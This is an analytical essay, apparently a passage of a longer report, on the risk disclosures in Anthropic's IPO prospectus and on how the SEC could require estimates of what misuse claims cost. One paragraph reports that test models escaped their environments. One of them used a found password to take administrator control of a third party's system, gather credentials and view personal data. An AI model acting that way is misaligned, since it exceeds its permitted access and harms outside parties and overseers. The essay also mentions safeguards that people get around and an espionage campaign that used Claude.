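Anthropic's prospectus gives 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's gives 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering and 50,400 in Quantinuum's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Quantinuum makes quantum computers, so very long risk sections aren't unique to companies that worry about catastrophe.

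Anthropic told investors that its business would suffer if bad actors caused damage with its models, "or if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". EconoTimes reports that the company warned that its most capable models could be useful to people seeking dangerous weapons, and that people might get around its safeguards. It also wrote that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, in a passage quoted by Nolan, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

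According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), Anthropic told investors that during its tests, four models had broken out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. An error in a test with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on a task that couldn't be completed, found a stored password and took administrator control of a third party's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were trying to escape human oversight.

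The passage on liability covers many of the same issues as the lawsuits against OpenAI. Almazora reports that Anthropic expects it may face claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law. These claims could arise from what its models write, what its agents do on their own, or how customers use the technology. The company said the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much it has to pay.

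Anthropic also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had sent it a civil investigative demand in October. The demand works like a subpoena and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. An investigation may end with no action, or with an order that costs little unless the company violates it. Facebook accepted an FTC order without a fine in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

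Sellers reports that the filing also includes uncapped indemnities. These add nothing to the cost of misuse if they cover only copyright claims, but they could be expensive if they extend to a customer's liability for harmful output. In the earlier hacking example, an uncapped indemnity that covered the breach could raise the developer's share of the cost from $300,000 to $4 million.

Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic said its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for such losses. The company added that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry. Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which commonly covers shareholder suits, including those under Section 11.

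Only one of these subjects comes with a dollar figure in the published accounts of the filing:

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | Amount reported |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and failed safeguards | Possible harm to the business; attacks with AI have already happened | None |
| Product liability and similar claims | Possible claims; product or service still undecided | None |
| Model breakouts during tests | Four models, with details of one intrusion | None |
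| FTC demand | Received in October; subjects listed | None |
| Indemnities | Some have no cap | None |
| Insurance | May be too small; insurers may lack capacity | None |
| Copyright settlement | Insurance did not pay all of it | $1.5 billion |

Nobody reported that the prospectus estimates what misuse claims might cost, and a prominent estimate would have been news. But the filing is long, and the notes to the accounts could hold figures that reporters didn't mention.

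Anthropic left these numbers out even though it was willing to disclose other large ones. A week after the first filing, it amended the filing to add its third-quarter results and a total of about $895.4 billion for its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. It could calculate that total by adding up the prices in its contracts, but no contract sets the amount a jury will award to someone injured by a stranger who misused its model.

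### How the filing measures up

Anthropic seems to have done everything Item 105 requires. Its warnings are about its own models, customers and insurance, and it didn't have to give probabilities or amounts. But the warnings are too long. A reader can't tell from 93 pages of risks that "could" harm the business whether misuse claims are a bigger threat than, say, the loss of a large customer. Anthropic had also put off a training run for more than a month to improve its security, Almazora reports, and it warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. Investors can't tell from such warnings whether the company thinks too much caution or too little would cost it more.

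Item 103 probably required Anthropic to disclose very little about misuse. None of the misuse suits discussed so far names it as a defendant. Its most prominent pending case is its own suit challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed its refusal to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute has a small connection to liability, because Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic may not have had to list the FTC's demand under Item 103 either. In 2012, a federal judge in New York held that the item didn't require Goldman Sachs to disclose that SEC staff were planning to recommend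 charges against it, because an investigation isn't yet a legal proceeding.

ASC 450-20 may not have required much either. The people and companies affected by the test incidents are the most likely claimants, since Anthropic has told them what happened. But viewing one person's data and changing some settings wouldn't normally lead to damages that matter to a company with $131 billion. Anthropic's accountants also had to consider events after the quarter ended on September 30, and Rijo notes that they did so up to November 2, which would include the FTC's demand.

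The rule against hypothetical warnings is the most likely to cause trouble. Anthropic handled the test incidents well by describing them as things that had happened, and it did the same with insurance. Saying only that coverage "may not" be enough could have been misleading, because the copyright settlement had already exceeded what insurers paid, but Anthropic disclosed that too.

The passage on safeguards is weaker. Anthropic warned of harm "if" its safeguards fail to prevent misuse, but by October 2026 it had already reported several such failures, including an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work. The quoted sentence about attacks that "have already" happened mentions AI's capabilities in general and doesn't name Claude. After a serious attack, a plaintiff would cite both sentences to argue that Anthropic had presented failures of its own safeguards as hypothetical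 and failures of other companies' safeguards as real.

Anthropic would have a stronger defense than Alphabet had. Alphabet had kept its fault secret, but Anthropic had published long reports on the attacks, so its investors had most of the facts. A court would also read the sentence together with the rest of the filing, which may describe the incidents elsewhere. And the plaintiff would need to show that the omission mattered. If the market already knew that criminals had used Claude, repeating it in the prospectus shouldn't have changed the price. Based on public information, a Section 11 claim over this wording looks weak. It could become stronger if Anthropic turned out to have known of a worse failure that it hadn't reported.

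The November amendment suggests that Anthropic was watching for this problem. According to Rijo, the company added that its internal estimates show it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It made the warning more concrete within a week, before the shares went on sale and while a correction was still easy.

### Candour as evidence

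Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The warning is correct and also applies to the prospectus, because a victim's lawyer could quote its risk factors to show that misuse was foreseeable.

Disclosing more lowers a company's risk of a shareholder suit but helps victims who sue it. The shareholder risk seems larger. Suppose frank risk factors raised the imaginary developer's chance of paying in each of its 40 routine suits from 30% to 35%. At $5 million a suit, that would cost it $10 million a year. A misleading omission that cost Anthropic's investors $1 a share could lead to damages of up to $980 million. Victims would have much of the same evidence anyway, because the developer in the example had published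 its misuse policies and safety research, as most large developers do.

Those incentives favour long, frank descriptions, but they apply much less to numbers. A figure for expected losses would help plaintiffs more than a general warning would, because they could use it to argue that the company knew roughly how many people its model would help to hurt and decided that paying them was cheaper than preventing the injuries. In a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto, jurors saw evidence that Ford had weighed the cost of a safer fuel system against the injuries it would prevent. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A developer's lawyers would have that case in mind when deciding whether to allow an estimate in the prospectus.

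### Critics, defenders and the market

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the required disclosure of risks is "one of the things that's great about our capital markets". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. Section 11 helps explain why, since a company can be sued for leaving out a risk but almost never for including one. The page count is therefore poor evidence of how honest or dangerous Anthropic is.

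Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic said too little about the dangers that matter most. He objects that it mentioned the risk to human existence only briefly and in the passive voice, treated its difficulties in controlling its models as ordinary engineering problems, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan called the same risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever. Both descriptions can be fair, because the filing is extreme by Wall Street's standards but more restrained than Anthropic's own executives have been. Dario Amodei, for example, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

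That figure is almost useless for estimating lawsuits, because extinction would leave nobody to sue. But it is awkward for a company that gives investors no probability for any smaller disaster. If Amodei thinks extinction is that likely, he presumably thinks a disaster that leaves people able to sue is more likely than the 0.1% a year in the worked example. A shareholder suing after such a disaster would ask whether the company's leaders had privately expected it, and whether the prospectus's cautious wording left that out.

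Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains instead that Anthropic listed the ways AI could hurt its shareholders but left out the harm its products might do to other people, and the chance that shareholders would eventually have to pay for that harm. His point about harm to other people is a criticism of securities law, which exists to protect people buying shares. Only his point about what shareholders might pay is a criticism of the filing, and that cost would reach them mainly through tort law. Anthropic did say this could happen, but it didn't say how much of the harm it would probably end up paying for, and neither the SEC's rules nor the accounting standard required it to.

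In a second article, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026), Sellers reports that the head of cyber insurance at Liberty took the filing's warning about the insurance industry's capacity seriously, calling it "a signal". That view carries some weight because an insurer would know whether such cover is available. But the signal concerns the size of the worst case, and an insurer with policies to sell has an interest in customers hearing it.

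It's hard to learn much about misuse from share prices. EconoTimes reported that Japan's Nikkei index rose 2.2% as AI shares rallied after the filing. Mowshowitz noted a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value on prediction markets, but attributed it to slower revenue growth. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A cost of $95 million a year forever is worth about $1.9 billion today at a 5% discount rate, or 0.1% of the company's value. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, the cost would be about 0.3% of the company's value. The shares could move by more than that in a few minutes for no clear reason, so the market could be taking misuse claims fully into account without anyone noticing.

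### What investors may learn next

SEC staff review a registration statement before it takes effect and send the company written comments, which can include requests for more detail about a risk or a lawsuit. They publish the letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the filing takes effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so any letters should appear in mid-December at the earliest. The letters and replies would be the best evidence of whether the staff asked for an estimate of liability and how Anthropic explained its absence. The first amendment to the registration statement doesn't settle the question. Rijo reads it as an update of the accounts rather than a response to the staff.

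OpenAI does not appear to have published a registration statement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, wrote that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft by June and that its offering is now expected in 2027. The rules would require much more of OpenAI than they did of Anthropic, because claimants have already sued it. Under Item 103, OpenAI would have to add together suits that raise largely the same issues, which might include the 37 suits over Tumbler Ridge and the suits by nine states. It would also have to decide whether a loss in each group was probable, reasonably possible or remote. If it called a loss reasonably possible, it would have to give a range or say that it couldn't. The plaintiffs' lawyers would read that disclosure before their next settlement talks.

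## How a regulator could require an estimate

Anthropic could sell shares without estimating the cost of misuse claims because no rule required an estimate. The SEC does ask for figures on some other costs that are hard to predict, such as those from a rise in interest rates or a wave of asbestos suits. A regulator could adapt most of what it needs from those rules.

### Rules that already ask for numbers

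The closest precedent for estimating a future loss is Item 305 of Regulation S-K, which covers market risk, the risk of losing money when interest rates, exchange rates or prices change. In the early 1990s some companies suffered large, unexpected losses on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on such rates and prices. The SEC's *Disclosure of Accounting Policies for Derivative Financial Instruments and Derivative Commodity Instruments* (1997) reports that the face value of derivatives worldwide grew from $7.1 trillion in 1989 to $69.6 trillion in 1995, though the amount at risk was often much smaller.

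Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information* reproduces the current text of the rule, which lets a company choose between three formats:

- A table lists the company's investments, debts and derivatives at their current values, with the cash flows that readers can expect from them in each of the next five years and in total after that.
- A sensitivity analysis gives the loss from a hypothetical change, normally at least 10% of the current rate or price. A company that owes $1 billion at a floating rate of 5% might report that a rise to 5.5% would cost it $5 million a year.
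- Value at risk is the loss that the company expects to exceed only rarely over a chosen period, normally no more than 5% of the time.

A company that uses either of the last two formats must describe its model and assumptions. Every company, whichever format it picks, must discuss what the figures leave out, give last year's figures and explain any material change.

Value at risk would be a poor measure of misuse claims. In the worked example, the 95% value at risk for the 40 routine suits would be $85 million if their outcomes were independent and $200 million if one ruling decided them all. For a catastrophe it would be zero, because the developer would have to pay for one only once in 5,000 years. A sensitivity analysis would be better because it gives the cost of an event without needing its probability.

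Item 103, the rule on lawsuits, sets numerical thresholds for which cases a company must report. Under the text published by FindLaw, if a government is a party to an environmental case and could impose a penalty, the company must disclose the case unless it reasonably expects to pay less than $300,000. The company can choose a higher threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is lower. The SEC set the threshold at $100,000 in 1982 and raised it in 2020, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

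For ordinary damages claims, Item 103's disclosure threshold is 10% of current assets, which could be about $13 billion for Anthropic. The company could therefore have to report a $2 million pollution penalty but be allowed to leave out $12 billion of misuse claims. A low threshold for government cases over AI safety would require companies to disclose suits like Florida's before anyone knows how a court will count violations. It would not cover private claims, and a rich company might have to list many cases too small to matter to investors.

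SEC staff have also published guidance on product and environmental liabilities in Staff Accounting Bulletin (SAB) Topic 5.Y. It suggests that a company facing many similar claims may need to disclose how many are pending, how many were filed during the year, how many it resolved, and the average settlement. The company may also need to explain the limits of its insurance, whether its insurers can pay, and how claims not yet made could change the total.

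Asbestos claims show how this works. Owens-Illinois, a glass company that had made asbestos pipe insulation until 1958, reported each year how many claimants it had at the start and end of the year, how many had filed, and how many claims it had disposed of. By the early 2010s it had disposed of a total of nearly 400,000 claims at an average of around $8,000 each, or about $3.2 billion. Investors could work out that total and see whether new claims were arriving faster than the company was disposing of old ones, but they still couldn't tell what the final cost would be. For years the company set aside money for only about three years of future payments. In 2020 the subsidiary that held the liabilities filed for bankruptcy, and the group later agreed to put $610 million into a trust for victims.

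Another example in the same bulletins is closer to the ChatGPT cases, since no AI developer faces anything like 400,000 misuse claims. An insurer covers a manufacturer that has sold millions of units of a product. A few users have recently reported serious health problems, and nobody has proved that the product caused them. The SEC's staff would still expect disclosure, because more claims are probable and there is a reasonable possibility that the product is responsible. The example concerns an insurer's accounts, but a developer must follow the same standard on loss contingencies.

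Under Article 16 of the European Union's Prospectus Regulation, a company must assess how important each risk is from its probability and the expected size of the harm. It must sort the risks into a few categories and order them by importance within each one. It may rate each risk low, medium or high, but it doesn't have to publish any figures. A 2024 amendment also bars generic risk factors that serve only as disclaimers.

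If Anthropic had sold its shares under that rule, investors might have learned whether it considered misuse a bigger threat than other risks in the same category. Its US prospectus doesn't make that clear. A ranking would help less with catastrophes, because annual chances of 0.1% and 1% would probably both count as "low", although the expected cost is ten times higher at 1%.

### A one-page table for misuse

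The table below combines these approaches for the imaginary developer in the worked example. Every figure is invented, and the amounts are what the developer would pay to claimants, excluding its own lawyers' fees.

| | Routine suits | Mass-casualty events | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims pending on January 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Filed during the year | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Closed without payment | 28 | 0 | 0 |
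| Closed with payment | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Pending on December 31 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Average payment | $5 million | None yet | None |
| Recorded in the accounts | $15 million | $0 | $0 |
| Further loss that is reasonably possible | $0 to $285 million | $0 to $150 million | Not applicable |
| Loss in the stress scenario | $300 million | $300 million | $100 billion |
| Insurance limit, shared by all three | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
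| Uninsured loss in the stress scenario | $100 million | $100 million | $99.8 billion |

The developer has recorded $15 million because it expects to settle three of the routine suits soon. The range in that column covers the other 57, at up to $5 million each. All 50 mass-casualty claimants were hurt in one attack, and the top of their range is based on a payment of $3 million to each. The accounting standard doesn't require a range for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

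Notes under the table would state the assumptions behind the stress scenarios. For routine suits, one ruling makes the developer pay in all 60 pending cases. For mass-casualty events, a second attack injures another 50 people, and all 100 claimants win. For a catastrophe, courts order the developer to pay the whole $100 billion. None of the scenarios includes punitive damages.

The notes should also identify which scenarios could happen together. A single ruling that developers owe a duty to bystanders might cause both of the first two. The developer would then owe $600 million but could collect the $200 million from its insurer only once. It would have to pay the remaining $400 million itself, twice what an investor would get by adding the two uninsured losses in the bottom row.

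The table leaves out the developer's expected cost of $95 million a year because that figure depends on guesses about probability. Investors can apply their own guesses to the amounts in the table.

### Letters, guidance or a rule

The SEC's staff could get part of this table without a new rule, by asking in a comment letter why a company gave no range for a possible loss. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* reports that the staff often ask this when a company says its estimates lack "precision and confidence". OpenAI could expect the question if its prospectus described the suits against it without figures. But the staff couldn't insist on the stress scenario for a catastrophe, because no current rule clearly requires one.

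Cybersecurity shows how a regulator can move from questions to a rule. In October 2011 SEC staff published guidance explaining how existing rules might apply to hacking, although none of them mentioned it. The staff gave the guidance more force by sending companies comment letters. In 2012 they asked Amazon about a breach at Zappos, its online shoe shop, that had exposed the data of millions of customers. Amazon first argued that it didn't need to mention the breach, but then agreed to tell investors that attacks had happened, not just that they could.

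In 2018, after a huge breach at the credit bureau Equifax, the commissioners issued guidance of their own. They told companies writing risk factors to consider the probability and size of future incidents and the cost of insurance. In July 2023 they voted three to two to adopt a rule that requires companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

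The rule took almost 12 years and still doesn't require an estimate of what future breaches would cost. The financial industry is already trying to change it. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from a group of trade associations, asks the SEC to revise the requirements for both the incident reports and the annual descriptions.

The SEC acted faster on market risk. Its staff reviewed about 500 companies' annual reports in 1994 and 1995 and used comments to get better disclosure. They still found three significant deficiencies, and the commissioners adopted Item 305 in 1997. Banks and companies worth more than $2.5 billion had to comply a year before everyone else. A misuse rule could similarly begin with the largest developers of hosted models. But by 1997 companies had already suffered large losses on derivatives, and banks had methods for measuring the risk.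 Misuse claims have no record of large payments and no accepted method for estimating their cost.

A new rule can also fail. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, that they never took effect, and that the agency proposed to rescind them in May 2026. Staff guidance is quicker to issue but easier to withdraw. A staff bulletin on how to account for customers' cryptocurrency lasted less than three years before the SEC rescinded it in January 2025.

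### What the SEC wants now

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has already proposed more AI disclosure, and the agency's chairman rejected the proposal. The committee adopted it by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight, and report how they deploy AI and its material effects on their operations and on consumers. Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, quotes a draft in which the committee preferred to use existing rules, including Items 103 and 303.

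The recommendation wouldn't have produced an estimate of misuse claims, because it mainly covered how ordinary companies use AI. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) criticises it for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of deploying AI.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told the committee that existing rules already require companies to report AI's material effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Commissioner Hester Peirce worried that a question about board oversight would push companies into setting up committees they didn't need. In a speech three months later, Atkins argued that if every new technology leads to new required items, "disclosure swiftly loses its discipline" (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, 2026).

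Atkins is right that the materiality standard already covers misuse. But Anthropic and SpaceX wrote their prospectuses under that standard, and neither gave investors a figure for what misuse of its models might cost. The standard also lets each company decide what matters, which makes it hard to compare developers.

The SEC is mostly trying to shorten filings. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) joked that the regulation had grown from the size of a gym locker to the size of an AI data centre. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that on November 13 the SEC proposed cutting back what companies disclose about executives' pay, in its biggest overhaul of those rules since 2006. When it moved to rescind the climate rules, the SEC (2026) quoted Atkins as saying that disclosure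 duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" and that their benefits should justify their costs.

The SEC under Atkins is therefore more likely to accept a misuse table that replaces text than one that adds to it. Atkins has asked whether risk factors inform investors or mainly protect companies from lawsuits. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026) describes two of his ideas for shortening them. The SEC could let companies refer to a separately published list of common risks, or protect them from liability for leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that hit most businesses. Misuse of a developer's own model is neither a common risk nor an event of that kind. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes Atkins as wanting companies to "focus on risks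 that are more distinctive to their business", and misuse is a highly distinctive risk for a company that sells access to a hosted model.

### Would the numbers do more harm than good?

Companies have successfully opposed a similar requirement before. In 2008 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, proposed requiring companies to disclose more about pending lawsuits, including more figures. Companies and their lawyers objected that plaintiffs would use the figures to work out what a defendant expected to pay. The board narrowed the proposal in 2010 and dropped it in 2012.

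The objection is strongest when a company has only a few cases. If the developer recorded $60 million for its one mass-casualty event, the claimants' lawyers would treat that as the opening offer. Asbestos companies had settled thousands of claims, so they could publish an average payment without revealing much about any one settlement, whereas an average of two settlements would reveal a lot about each. A rule could let developers withhold averages until they had paid, for example, ten claims, and combine small categories until then.

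Even a well-hidden average would probably cost the developer something, because no plaintiff would want to accept less than the average. A 10% increase in the developer's 12 payments would add $6 million a year. That would be a real cost to shareholders, but a small one for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

A jury might also punish a company for calculating what injuries would cost, as happened in the Ford Pinto case. The SEC could reduce that danger by writing the stress scenario itself. For example, it could require every large developer to report what would happen if courts ordered it to pay $10 billion in one year, including how much its insurers would cover and whether it would have to borrow. A developer could then tell a jury that the $10 billion was the SEC's figure and not its own forecast.

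A common scenario would also help avoid false precision. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so a single expected cost would look far more certain than it is. A bad estimate would also take a long time to detect. If a bank calculates a 95% value at risk every day, its losses should exceed that figure on 12 or 13 of about 250 trading days, so a badly wrong model shows up within a year. If a developer calculates the figure annually, its losses should exceed it only about once in 20 years. With a common scenario, the developer reports its insurance, cash and contracts, which an auditor or a journalist can check.

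Companies already follow rules that allow some imprecision. Item 303 requires them to explain how sensitive their most uncertain accounting estimates are to the underlying assumptions, if that information is material and reasonably available.

Developers' lawyers would also worry about investors' suits under Section 11, since the safe harbor for forecasts doesn't normally cover an IPO. When the SEC designed Item 305, it dealt with this problem by proposing in 1996 to extend the safe harbor to market-risk figures from "all types of issuers and transactions". It could do the same for a misuse table. The protection should cover only the table's stress scenarios, because a developer can count its lawsuits accurately. The drawback is that investors would find it harder to sue a company that published an overly optimistic scenario.

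The last worry is that companies would turn the table into boilerplate. Anthropic's risk section was already very long, and another page might only make it longer. Experience with Item 305 partly supports this worry. PLI's *The Mystery of Market Risk Disclosures* calls it "a maze of detailed rules", and many companies satisfy part of it with one sentence saying that a 10% move in exchange rates wouldn't have a material effect.

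But investors can notice when a numerical sentence like that turns out to be wrong. In the first half of 2025 the US dollar fell by more than 10% against other major currencies, so readers could compare companies' predictions with what happened. No event could disprove a warning that misuse "could" harm the business. The company would also find it hard to reuse the claim counts, because they change every year and it would have to explain why.

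### The Public Risk Statement

Even a good misuse table would show only what shareholders might pay. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the costs its products impose on everyone else. He would start from a 103-entry register of AI harms that he compiled in a research project with the charity Oxfam, drawing on investigations, court cases, media coverage and technical reports. The register records who bore the cost and whether a remedy is ready. One entry concerns people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. Anthropic would also have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it.

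Chakravorti bases this requirement on Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation, not on securities law. Such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware already requires these companies to report periodically on how they have served those people.

That law is a weak basis for requiring a detailed account of harm. The report goes to shareholders, the company largely decides what goes in it, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the company's duty to the public. OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, but SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, is not. Anthropic could publish the statement voluntarily, but its lawyers would worry, as they would with the misuse table, about helping plaintiffs, and no safe harbor would protect the company from a victim's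 suit.

A Public Risk Statement could still record losses that tort law leaves with the victims. In the earlier example of a hacked app, 200 client companies lost a total of $10 million, and the model's developer paid $300,000 of it. The misuse table would include the $300,000, while a Public Risk Statement could report the $10 million.
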